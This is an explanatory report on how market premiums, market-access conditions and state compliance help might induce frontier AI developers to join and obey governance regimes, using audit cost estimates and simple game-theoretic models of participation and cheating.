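# Commercial incentives for companies to join a governance regime: market premiums, market access and state help with compliance

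## What a company gives and what it gets when it joins a governance regime

A *governance regime* is a set of standards for companies, with a way of checking them and consequences for breaking them. American hospitals, electricity suppliers, nuclear plants and shops that take payment cards all operate under one. Governments make some regimes compulsory. Others are voluntary, and whoever runs them has to offer companies something in return for joining, because meeting standards and undergoing outside checks costs money. In artificial intelligence (AI), the main candidates for membership are *frontier developers*, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. A government can offer them better-paid public contracts, entry to a valuable market, or help with the cost of complying. Whether a profit-seeking company accepts depends partly on what it has to give up.

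### What a member gives up

Meeting a regime's standard takes money and staff. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American security regimes for the research organisation RAND. They found that small defence contractors pay for the initial changes and then keep paying for system upgrades, revised security plans, regular assessments and training. This burden deters some of them from seeking or keeping defence work.

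A company loses sales when joining a regime delays its product. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* describes a US executive order under which certain frontier developers may give limited access to a model for security testing, for a short period before its public release. A developer that waits for the test results earns nothing from the model in the meantime, while a rival outside the arrangement can launch. Queues make the wait longer. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, has struggled to keep up with applications, and according to Mitch and colleagues some agencies have used uncertified services instead.

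Inspections can also expose a company's secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that deep access for auditors could expose valuable designs to leaks, theft or sabotage, and that an auditor who works for several AI companies might carry know-how from one to another. They suggest borrowing safeguards from company mergers, such as nondisclosure agreements and "clean rooms", isolated environments in which outsiders can analyse sensitive material under controlled conditions. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe the same difficulty between countries as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the openness that proves compliance may also help a rival.

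Finally, a member gives up some freedom to change its products. Developers adjust their products constantly, and Brundage and colleagues point out that switching on a new tool or loosening a filter can alter the risk enough to make an earlier audit misleading. Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme for AI sold to federal agencies in which a developer would need a new assessment after every major model update. A member that drops an expensive safeguard because a competitor has dropped it could therefore lose its certificate.

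### How outsiders check an AI developer

*Verification* means that someone other than the company checks whether it meets the standard, for example through audits, tests, inspections or technical monitoring. *Certification* is a formal statement by a recognised body that a company or product has passed verification. A pledge requires neither, so outsiders have to take the company's word. Verification costs more than a pledge because outsiders must gather evidence that would convince them even if the company had reason to mislead them, and the company must give them access to its files, models and machines.

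In a document audit, auditors read safety policies, incident reports and records of release decisions, then interview staff to learn whether the company's practice matches its documents. In model testing, they set the model dangerous tasks, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and try to get round its safeguards. They may also test a version without safeguards to learn the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. "Compute accounting" compares the computing power a company has with the uses it declares. A large undeclared training run would show up as computing power with no declared use.

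Computing use is the hardest of these to check. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Harack and colleagues sort the available techniques into four kinds:

- observation from outside without the other side's cooperation, for instance by satellite;
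- mechanisms built into AI chips;
- separate checking hardware placed elsewhere, for instance in network equipment;
- people, through inspections and interviews.

By one estimate, separate hardware might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, while new chip features would take several years to spread. Inspections can start sooner but are less reliable and create their own security problems.

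Some of these tools can protect secrets while they expose violations. As the developer's machines run, they issue a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data they process, without revealing the data. The developer later supplies the data to a neutral data centre, which uses the string to prove that nobody has swapped the data. A program there tests the data against the rules, and only the result leaves the building. The system that Harack and colleagues describe would still take a few years of serious effort to build at scale. They say that each extra degree of certainty may mean higher spending, weaker security, delays and slower computing.

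Checks can also cover the use of a model after its release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling such use and finds that fifteen already have a commercial technical base. That finding holds when the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to evade the rules.

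How much to spend on an audit depends on how much deception the auditor needs to rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and estimate their prices with "very high uncertainty".

| Level of assurance | Duration | What auditors can see | What may still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through test access; a small set of internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
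| Moderate | Months | Part of the models' inner workings; logs, safety files and staff interviews | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Evasion methods that the designers have never met | Several million dollars a year |

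In January 2026 they thought only limited assurance was achievable immediately, and expected moderate assurance to follow within months. Even the highest of these fees is small for a company that spends billions on data centres. Such a company probably worries more about delay, exposed secrets and lost freedom than about the fee.

### What a member gets in return

A *market premium* is the higher price or extra sales that a member earns from governments or private buyers because it is certified. When the US government offered tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances, shoppers moved towards the models that qualified. The law professor Arbel (2026) adds in *Catalytic Regulation* that Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers also redesigned products to qualify, so a premium in a large market can influence foreign companies that the government has no power to regulate in their home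 countries. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help AI developers similarly, by making them stand out when governments and regulated industries choose suppliers and by giving insurers the information they need to offer cover.

A *market access condition* is a rule that only members may sell in or supply a given market, or that only certified products may be sold or supplied there. For example, an online storage company that loses its FedRAMP authorisation can no longer work with federal agencies. An access condition determines whether a company can make a sale at all, whereas a premium makes a sale more profitable or more likely.

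*Compliance resources* are help from the state that lowers the cost of meeting the standard: testing, advice, grants, computing power or threat intelligence (information about likely attackers and their methods). A small medical practice with no security specialist can use templates and interactive tools from the US health department to carry out the risk assessment that patient-privacy law requires.

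*Legal relief*, which often accompanies these three inducements, reduces members' legal exposure, for example through a safe harbour (protection from some lawsuits or penalties) or a presumption that they obey the law. Under US copyright law, a video site does not have to pay damages for what its users upload if it removes pirated clips when the owners complain and meets certain other conditions. Even without a safe harbour, an audit may help a company in court. Brundage and colleagues argue that it can document, before any harm occurs, that the company took reasonable care.

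An inducement works best when it is an *excludable benefit*, meaning one that the organisers can withhold from companies that do not join. A public contract is a clear example. Public trust in AI is much harder to withhold. A serious accident at one developer could damage the whole industry, so every developer gains when members prevent one, including *free riders*, which are companies that enjoy a benefit of the regime without bearing its costs.

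Companies may also join because they fear stricter compulsory rules if voluntary participation fails. This prospect is called a *background threat*, and it can be mildly worded. For example, the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a statement that it may in time make sense to turn its steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

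### Joining and complying

Joining a regime and keeping its rules are separate decisions for a company. The *participation condition* requires that a company gain more by joining and complying than by staying outside. The *compliance condition* requires that a member gain more by keeping the rules than by secretly breaking them. Each condition is a comparison of two sums of money, and a regime can satisfy one but not the other.

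A company can take the reward for joining a regime and skip some of the work, as some American defence contractors did. The Department of Defense made cybersecurity standards a condition of certain contracts and at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance. The contracts were valuable enough to attract companies, but when auditors visited a sample of contractors in 2019, they found security controls missing or inconsistently applied. Some contractors lacked multifactor authentication, a routine safeguard that requires a second proof of identity at login. Because the audits covered only a sample, they do not show how common the failures were across the industry. Mitch and colleagues report that the department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

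The opposite failure may also occur, where a company that would have kept every rule stays outside because meeting the standard costs more than it would earn from membership. This failure is harder to see because no inspector visits the company.

A benefit reserved for members can encourage companies both to join and to comply if the organisers can take it back. FedRAMP's managers, for example, can suspend or revoke an authorisation, so a member that cheats risks losing what it gained by joining. This deters cheating only if members think they are likely to be caught.

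### What staying outside is worth

A company compares membership with the profit it could make without joining, and that profit differs greatly from one business to another.

A company that sells a lot to governments has the most to lose by staying out of a regime tied to public contracts. If agencies may buy only certified systems, it loses those sales by refusing to join. Mitch and colleagues observe that companies that do not rely on government contracts can decline the requirements and the work of meeting them.

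A company that sells a consumer app earns its income from many individual users, few of whom will ever read an audit report. It can ignore a public purchasing rule and lose little income. A rule that barred uncertified apps from an entire country would give it a much stronger reason to join. Bad publicity might also do so, since public disclosure of violations most affects businesses that depend on customers' trust.

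An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and run. Many copies run on machines the developer does not control and bring it no direct payment, so a premium would have little revenue to increase. Governments would also struggle to keep a freely copied file out of a market. Verification is also more limited. Ansari treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage, and notes that users can remove a model's built-in safeguards by retraining it. However, a developer that has already published its weights has fewer secrets for an inspector to expose, and if it also sells a hosted version to businesses, it may want a certificate for that version.

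Some developers hardly sell anything. Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that does not prioritize selling to businesses, or even releasing anything outside the company. Customers can put almost no pressure on such a company, though its investors and insurers might.

The burden of joining also depends on a company's size. A $1 million audit costs 10% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. The value of staying out depends on which other companies have joined, because companies under a set of rules want their rivals under the same rules, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

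### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic theory identifies the quantities that decide whether a company joins or cheats and the direction of each one's effect, but it cannot supply their values. For example, a model may prove that a big enough premium will attract members without showing whether buyers would pay it.

Experiments measure behaviour directly. Researchers who assign buyers or auditors at random to different conditions can be fairly sure what caused any difference between the groups. But the results may not apply to AI governance, because a shopper who pays a little more for a labelled product is in a very different position from a ministry choosing an AI supplier.

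The records of other industries involve real money over many years, but companies usually chose whether to join, and those that did may already have been unusual. Arbel cites a voluntary programme of the US workplace safety agency whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. The programme may have made those workplaces safer, or safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply. Mitch and colleagues also could not establish which of their seven regimes produced the best security, because there is little public information on how well the companies in them perform.

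Laws, contract terms and official programmes show exactly what governments offer AI developers today, but not whether any developer would have behaved differently without the offer. Membership lists are the closest evidence of how developers respond, but they cover only a handful of companies and don't show whether those companies complied after joining. The companies also often faced several inducements and a background threat at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these led them to join.

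## Theory: when one company gains by joining and by keeping the rules

A company considering a governance regime can join and keep the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. Economists compare such options by expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing €50 million, for example, counts as a loss of €5 million.

In August 2026, an author without formal training in game theory posted a short model of this choice for AI developers. The author picked the numbers for illustration, but the model covers both joining and complying, and readers can check its arithmetic by hand.

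### The two conditions in symbols

The model has seven main quantities. The money amounts below are in billions of euros.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| V | What membership is worth to the company, before costs | 0.48 |
| C | The cost of keeping the rules | 0.20 |
| G | The extra gain from secretly breaking them, such as an earlier launch | 0.35 |
| H | The cost of hiding a violation | 0.10 |
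| F | The loss from a penalty, such as a fine or a lost licence | 1.46 |
| p_cheat | The chance that a cheating member suffers the penalty | 0.50 |
| p_honest | The chance that an honest member suffers it by mistake | 0.06 |

The model sets the value of staying outside at zero. An honest member receives V, pays C and runs a small risk of a mistaken penalty. The participation condition is therefore:

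V − C − p_honest × F > 0

With the example values, this is 0.48 − 0.20 − 0.09 ≈ 0.19, so an honest company gains roughly €190 million by joining.

A cheating member also receives V. It avoids C, gains G, pays H to hide what it is doing and runs a larger risk of the penalty, which makes its expected value V + G − H − p_cheat × F. Honesty pays when the honest member's total is higher. V appears in both totals and cancels out, leaving the compliance condition:

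(p_cheat − p_honest) × F > G + C − H

The right-hand side is what a company gains by cheating before any penalty, here 0.45. The left-hand side is the extra penalty it should expect if it cheats, here 0.44 × 1.46, or 0.64. Keeping the rules is therefore better than cheating by 0.19. Joining is better than staying out by the same amount, because F was chosen to make the two margins equal.

Since V cancels out, making membership more valuable attracts companies but doesn't make them more likely to keep the rules unless the organisers take the benefit away from cheats. The lost benefit then counts as part of F.

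### Why a larger penalty can keep honest companies away

Suppose the penalty is €1 billion. A cheating member then expects to gain €0.23 billion and an honest one €0.22 billion, so the company joins and cheats. If the penalty is €5 billion, cheating is clearly unprofitable, but an honest member now expects to lose €0.30 billion to mistaken penalties. That is more than the €0.28 billion that membership is worth to it after compliance costs, so the company stays outside.

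The penalty has to lie between two limits. The lower limit, below which cheating pays, is (G + C − H) / (p_cheat − p_honest), or 1.02. The upper limit, above which an honest company refuses to join, is (V − C) / p_honest, or 4.67. Changing the quality of detection moves these limits in different ways:

| Change to the example | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty at which an honest company joins |
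|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Chance of penalising a cheat rises from 50% to 75% | 0.65 | 4.67 |
| Chance of penalising a cheat falls from 50% to 25% | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| Chance of a mistaken penalty falls from 6% to 3% | 0.96 | 9.33 |
| Chance of a mistaken penalty rises from 6% to 9% | 1.10 | 3.11 |

Catching more cheats gives companies more reason to keep the rules. It does not harm honest companies, so it does not discourage them from joining. Mistaking fewer honest companies for cheats encourages companies both to join and to keep the rules.

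This holds only if the auditors become better at telling honest companies from cheats. If they simply become more suspicious, they might penalise 75% of cheats but also 31% of honest members. The gap is still 44 percentage points, so deterring a cheat still takes a penalty of 1.02. But an honest company now accepts a penalty of at most 0.90, so no penalty satisfies both conditions. Deeper inspections can also raise C, for instance by exposing secrets. If the inspections that catch 75% of cheats doubled C to 0.40, the largest acceptable penalty would fall from 4.67 to 1.33.

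The point about mistakes holds beyond this one model. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey the economics of law enforcement and explain that errors in either direction weaken deterrence. Letting a violator off lowers the expected penalty for a violation. Punishing an innocent party raises the expected penalty for good behaviour, which reduces the gain from behaving well and also discourages people from taking part in useful activities at all.

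Governments may still prefer large fines because inspections are expensive. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an authority can raise the fine, inspect less often and deter just as many violations. In the example, doubling F to 2.92 and halving both probabilities leaves both conditions unchanged. This works if companies care only about their expected loss. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when those facing the fine dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum. A cautious company would rather face a 6% chance of wrongly losing €1.46 billion than a 3% chance of wrongly losing €2.92 billion, though the expected loss is the same.

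A fine also can't exceed what a company owns, and the law often caps it much lower. Under the EU's AI Act, the fine for a provider of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) can reach 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If cheating earned that company €450 million, as in the example, the fine alone would not be enough to deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. Other losses, such as lost customers, would have to make up the difference.

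*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes lost reputation in a similar calculation for Indian data-protection law. In its example, a company saves 100 million rupees a year by neglecting the law's safeguards but risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. If there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, the company's expected loss is 525 million rupees, more than it saves, so it complies. It would comply at any probability above about 3%. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. The calculation's inputs are illustrative too, and it assumes that honest companies are never penalized. It has no participation condition because a company can't opt out of the law.

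### How many others must join first

The value of membership, V, may depend on who else is in the regime. In the model, V = V0 + ΔV × c. V0 is what membership would be worth to a company that joined alone, ΔV is the additional value if everyone joined, and c is coverage, the share of frontier AI capacity that is inside the regime and credibly verified. In the example, V0 is 0, ΔV is 0.80 and c is 60%, so V is 0.48.

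A company gains by joining only when the value of membership, V, exceeds 0.29, the sum of the compliance cost and the expected mistaken penalty. This requires the regime to cover more than 36% of frontier capacity. At 30% coverage, V is 0.24 and an honest company stays out. A regime that starts with no members would never reach the threshold, because no company would want to be among the first to join. A larger penalty raises the threshold, to 55% when F is 4.

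Commercial incentives can get such a regime started, because a public contract is worth as much to the first member as to the tenth. If contracts or other benefits raised V0 to 0.29, a company would join even with no other members. The straight-line relation between coverage and value and the fixed value of staying outside are both assumptions, and free riders may also gain as coverage grows.

### The premium that keeps a seller honest

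A company may also stay honest because cheating would cost it future income. If buyers pay more for a high-quality product than it costs to make, a seller caught cheating loses that extra income for good. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the extra payment must be to deter cheating. The journal version is *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983).

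In the model, buyers learn a product's quality only one period after they buy it, so they judge each seller by the quality it delivered last time. A product of quality q costs c(q) to make and sells for p(q). The lowest legal quality is q0, and competition pushes its price down to its cost, c(q0), because its buyers know that sellers can't legally deliver anything worse. The interest rate per period is r.

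Two arguments determine the price. One is that an established seller must not gain by cheating. A cheat makes a product of the lowest legal quality, sells it once at the high price and leaves the market with p(q) − c(q0). An honest seller earns a smaller profit, p(q) − c(q), but earns it now and in every later period. At interest rate r, that stream of profits is worth (1 + r)/r times a single period's profit. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if:

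(1 + r)/r × [p(q) − c(q)] ≥ p(q) − c(q0)

Rearranging gives a lower limit on the price: p(q) ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q0)].

The other argument is that newcomers must not gain by entering. A newcomer has no reputation, so it has to sell its first high-quality product at the price of the worst one and loses c(q) − c(q0). From then on it earns p(q) − c(q) each period, which is worth [p(q) − c(q)]/r at the start. If these later profits exceeded the first loss, more companies would enter and push the price down. This gives an upper limit, p(q) ≤ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q0)]. The limits are identical, so only one price is possible:

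p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q0)]

The premium is the interest rate multiplied by the amount a seller saves by cheating. Say a safe product costs $100 to make, the worst legal product costs $80, and the interest rate is 5%. The premium is 5% of $20, or $1, so the safe product sells for $101. A seller who cheats makes $21 once, which equals the value today of the $1 an honest seller makes now and in every later period. A newcomer loses $20 at first and then earns a stream of profits worth $20.

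A premium as low as 1% is enough only if buyers notice cheating quickly. If they take five periods, a company that cheats can save $20 five times before it loses its reputation, so the premium has to be (1.05⁵ − 1) × $20, or about $5.50. If each period's cheating has only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the interest rate in the formula is in effect ten times higher and the premium is $10. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to judge even after buying the product. A developer that skips safety tests might also sell its model for a long time before anyone notices.

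Faster verification therefore saves buyers money. Cutting the delay from five periods to one lowers the premium by about $4.50 per product, so a government that bought a million products each period could spend up to about $4.5 million a period on audits without losing money.

The formula also shows that buyers have to pay a company more than the cost of compliance to keep it honest. At a price of $100, the seller only recovers what it spends on quality. It earns no profit that it could lose, and it can gain $20 by cheating.

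A higher legal minimum for quality makes the premium smaller. Suppose the government bans the worst products, so that the cheapest legal one costs $90 to make. A cheat can then save only $10, and the premium falls from $1 to 50 cents, or from $10 to $5 when cheating is hard to detect. Buyers who want high quality benefit, but those who preferred the cheap product can no longer buy it. For AI, this suggests that compulsory basic rules and a voluntary certificate can work together, because stricter basic rules reduce what a government has to pay to keep certified companies honest. The basic rules must be hard to evade, because Shapiro assumes that nobody sells below the legal minimum.

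Buyers also need to know how much quality costs to produce. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) derives the same price from an earlier model by Klein and Leffler, then allows companies' costs to differ. A second seller might need $110 to make the safe product but, like the first, only $80 to make the worst one. At $101 it would lose $9 on every honest sale, so it would rather cheat once and leave with $21. Keeping both sellers honest would require a price of $111.50.

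A cheaper solution is a visible, nonrefundable expense at the start. Spending $21 cancels the profit from a single round of cheating, so the second seller stays away, while the first can earn the money back through years of honest sales. Rasmusen and Perri have spending such as advertising in mind, but a costly first audit might serve the same purpose. A $21 audit would use up the first seller's entire profit in this example, so a slightly higher fee would drive away the honest company too.

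### Market access as a threshold

Under a market access condition, a company must either join or give up the whole market. It joins as long as its profit from that market exceeds the cost of getting in.

Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of $400 million before compliance costs, and 8% of that profit comes from a market that is about to require certification. Staying out of the regime would cost it $32 million a year. If compliance costs $20 million a year, the company is $12 million a year better off joining. At that compliance cost, it would gain by joining for any market that supplied more than 5% of its profit.

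Now suppose the rules delay the company's launches everywhere, and the delay costs it $16 million in other countries. Joining then costs $36 million in total, more than the market is worth, so the company leaves. It might stay if it could sell a certified version in the closed market and release a separate version elsewhere without waiting.

| Choice | Gain or loss compared with leaving the market |
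|---|---|
| One certified version everywhere, with delays | $32m − $20m − $16m = −$4m |
| A separate version elsewhere, costing $5m a year to maintain | $32m − $20m − $5m = +$7m |
| A separate version elsewhere, costing $14m a year to maintain | $32m − $20m − $14m = −$2m |

The company stays only if it can maintain the separate version for less than $12 million a year. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the same two decisions: whether to remain in a market with stricter rules, and whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. They argue that a separate version is expensive when the rules affect something fundamental, because the developer has to split the product early and maintain two systems. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine requires only a surface change for local users, while a rule about how the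 developer trains the underlying model may require two models. A company cannot avoid a rule about the security of the whole company by making a separate version.

Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market in 2022, which would be well above the break-even point in this example. But they stress that the market's size after the rules take effect is what matters. If compliance made the product worse and halved its sales in the closed market, the company above would be spending $20 million to protect $16 million, and it would leave.

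A developer can hold back one product without leaving a market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, tracks 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release mainly to regulation, above all data-protection law. The companies kept selling in Europe while they postponed particular models there, so residents of the regulated market lost out. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told policymakers to take such delays into account when they design AI rules. The problem may be shrinking, since GovAI found no publicly released model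 that a company delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026.

An access condition also gives companies no reason to do more than the minimum. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, show this with a model in which a regulator blocks any AI system below a certain level of compliance. Developers that value deployment more than the cost of compliance spend exactly enough to pass, and the others don't submit a system. In a second version of the model, the regulator also pairs the passing systems at random and rewards the more compliant one in each pair, for example with a tax credit or a faster review. Developers then spend more than the minimum in the hope of winning. Some that would have stayed out now take part, because deployment and the chance of a reward are together worth more to them than the cost of compliance.

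In simulations, the prize raised participation by up to 15%, but it made little difference when compliance cost very little or was too expensive for almost every developer. These figures depend on assumptions about how much developers value deployment, and no real companies took part. The simulated regulator also measures compliance accurately, so developers cannot cheat. The result therefore supports combining market access with a premium to attract members, but it does not show how to prevent members from cheating.

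### Why help with costs does more for joining than for honesty

Compliance resources lower C. In the participation condition, each euro of help raises the gain from joining by one euro. In the original example, a grant of €120 million would raise that gain from about €190 million to about €310 million. A grant could also bring in a company for which membership is worth less than the full cost.

C also appears in the compliance condition, so the model implies that help with costs strengthens the incentive to comply by the same amount, but this is true only of help that lowers the cost of continuing to comply. Suppose that €120 million of the €200 million compliance cost pays for new equipment, advice and a first assessment, and the other €80 million pays for continuing to comply. A grant for the setup costs persuades the company to join, but the company has already spent the setup money by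 the time it considers cheating. With or without the grant, it would then gain €330 million by cheating, which is the €80 million saved on compliance plus €350 million from the violation, less €100 million to hide it.

Even if the state paid the entire cost of compliance, companies would still be tempted to cheat, because G would remain. With C at zero, deterring cheating in the example would still take a penalty of about €570 million. A developer that wants to launch before a rival, for instance, may skip a free test because the test takes time. Free testing can still reduce cheating if the testers report what they find, because that raises the chance of catching a cheat.

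### What the models leave out

The two conditions assume that a company chooses once, with fixed values. A real developer chooses again with each new model, and its temptation to cheat changes. If a rival's approaching launch raised G from 0.35 to 0.55, the member in the example would switch from honesty to cheating, even though the regime's rules and penalties had not changed.

The sellers in Shapiro's model expect to stay in business forever, and they value next year's profit almost as much as this year's. An AI developer might believe that the next two years will decide which companies survive. If it discounted the future at 50% a period, the premium in the example would be $10 even if buyers noticed cheating after one period. Shapiro's market also has many sellers, none of which can set its own price, whereas only a few companies develop frontier AI. A developer with few competitors may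 already earn large profits that it would lose in a scandal, so a smaller premium might be enough to stop it from cheating. But its customers may also have no alternative supplier, in which case losing a certificate would hurt it less.

The models also treat a company as one person. Polinsky and Shavell note that a violator is often an organisation whose employees make their own choices. An engineer who will receive a bonus for an early launch may hide a failed test even when hiding it would hurt the company. And the models treat the chance of catching a cheat as a fixed number, although it depends on auditors who may have their own reasons to overlook a violation.

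The largest omission is harm to the public, since both conditions count only the company's gains and losses. According to Polinsky and Shavell, a violator takes full account of the harm it causes when the fine equals that harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation caused €10 billion of damage and had a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be €20 billion. That is more than four times the largest penalty at which an honest company in the example would still join, so a voluntary regime could not impose it without losing its members.

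## Theory: how rivals and governments change the calculation

The first model above set the value of staying outside a regime at zero, whatever anyone else did. In practice, that value depends on what governments and rivals do. A government may pass a compulsory law if too few companies join, an outsider may benefit from work its rivals do, and a new government may cancel its predecessor's promises. Most of the theory about these reactions comes from environmental economics, because governments have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluting industries since the early 1990s.

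### What a threat of legislation can obtain

The threat of compulsory rules makes staying outside a voluntary regime less attractive. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that offers a company a voluntary agreement, knowing that a legislature may impose rules if the talks fail. With a single company, they found that some agreement always benefits both sides, since a voluntary standard can give the company more freedom in how it meets the goal. The strictness of the agreement depends on how likely the legislature is to act.

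An example with invented numbers shows why. A standard of strictness s costs the company €s² million a year and brings the public a benefit of €20s million. The best standard for society is 10, with a cost of €100 million and a benefit of €200 million. A law would also set the standard at 10, but its rigid procedures would raise the cost to €125 million. The company accepts any agreement that costs no more than it expects to lose from the law. The regulator accepts any agreement that is at least as good for society as waiting to see whether the law passes.

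| Chance of a law | Weakest standard the regulator accepts | Average strictness if both sides wait | Strictest standard the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 4 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 8 | 10.0 |

As a law becomes more likely, both the weakest and the strongest standards that the two sides could agree on rise. Bargaining power determines where the agreement falls between them. A company that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will get a standard near the weak end, below the average result of waiting for a law. An 80% chance of a law makes the best standard possible but does not guarantee it. Segerson and Miceli reach the same conclusion for the general case.

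In a 1998 article the two economists compared this threat with a subsidy that covers part of the company's costs. A subsidy works without a threat, but the taxes that fund it do some economic damage. If each euro of subsidy costs society an extra 30 cents, and the government has to cover the company's whole cost, the best standard for the government to fund in the example falls from 10 to 7.7. Combining the two tools reduces the subsidy needed. With a 40% chance of a law, the company will spend €50 million of its own money, so the government can obtain the best standard with a subsidy of €50 million instead of €100 million.

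Companies can also influence the threat of legislation. Glachant (2004) assumes that the polluter lobbies the legislature and that the voluntary agreement is not legally binding. The agreement then never reaches the best result for society, but it sometimes does better than the law the legislature would have passed under lobbying. A weak agreement may therefore be worth having if lobbying would also weaken the law.

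Industries sometimes restrain themselves before anyone offers them an agreement. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* treats regulation as something consumers must organise and pay to obtain, so companies can restrain themselves just enough that the effort is no longer worthwhile. Its data on toxic chemicals fit this account, because releases fell where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, rose. But membership is an indirect measure of that threat, and companies may also have been responding to customers or neighbours who cared about pollution.

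### Why a threat can leave a regime half empty

When a whole industry faces a threat, each company would like the others to do the work of averting it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical companies. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. Cutting emissions by x units costs a company x² dollars.

The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the companies don't achieve this voluntarily, the regulator will tax emissions at $4 a unit. Each company would then spend $4 to cut 2 units and pay $32 in tax on its other 8, leaving it with $64.

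If both companies join a voluntary agreement, each cuts 2 units and keeps $96 of its $100. If only one joins, it has to make the whole 4-unit cut, which costs it $16 and leaves it with $84, while the outsider keeps its full $100.

| One company's choice | Its profit if the other joins | Its profit if the other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | $96 | $84 |
| Stay out | $100 | $64 |

Each company does better by staying out if its rival joins, and by joining if its rival stays out, because doing all the work still costs less than the tax. In the stable outcome, exactly one company joins, but the theory doesn't determine which. The regulator still gets its 16-unit cut, but the cut costs $16 in total, compared with $8 if the companies had shared it.

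The same thing happens in larger industries. Suppose ten companies with these costs had to cut 20 units between them. Four members could do it by cutting 5 units each, which would leave each with $75. A fifth company would lose $16 by joining, so it stays out. None of the four leaves, because three members would have to cut almost 7 units each, at a cost of $44, and would rather pay the tax. Dawson and Segerson prove that this holds generally: when a group meets the target voluntarily, the only stable group is the smallest one that can do so profitably. If no company could afford to meet the target alone, it is also possible that nobody joins.

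Their result assumes that one company can make up for another by cutting more. This is true of many pollutants but much less so of AI safety. A developer that tests its own model twice can't undo the harm from a rival's untested one. A government that wants every frontier developer to meet a standard might therefore threaten to legislate unless all of them join. In the two-company example, an outsider would then face the tax and earn $64 instead of $100, so it would join if it expected its rival to join.

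That threat has its own weakness, because a single refusal triggers the law and companies may doubt that a government would legislate against a whole industry because of one small developer. Laboratory tests of threatened pollution taxes suggest that the design of a threat matters. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, report that the results depended critically on how severe the tax was and whether participants could talk to each other.

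### Benefits that only members receive

An excludable benefit changes the two-company example. Dawson and Segerson don't include one, but suppose each company that joins receives a benefit worth b dollars, such as extra profit from public contracts.

| One company's choice | Its profit if the other joins | Its profit if the other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 96 + b | 84 + b |
| Stay out | 100 | 64 |

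If the rival stays out, a company does best by joining, even without the benefit b. If the rival joins, joining leaves the company with $96 + b and staying out leaves it with $100. Once b exceeds $4, each company gains by joining whatever the other does, so both join. A market access condition has the same effect if outsiders lose sales worth more than $4. The two tools differ in who bears the cost. A premium of $5 leaves each member with $101, but somebody has to pay for it, whereas an access condition leaves each member with $96 and costs the treasury nothing directly.

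If the benefit is more than $4, each company would join without the threat, provided that it only had to cut its own 2 units. The threat matters when the benefit alone is too small to make both companies join. At b = 3, one company joins under the threat and neither joins without it.

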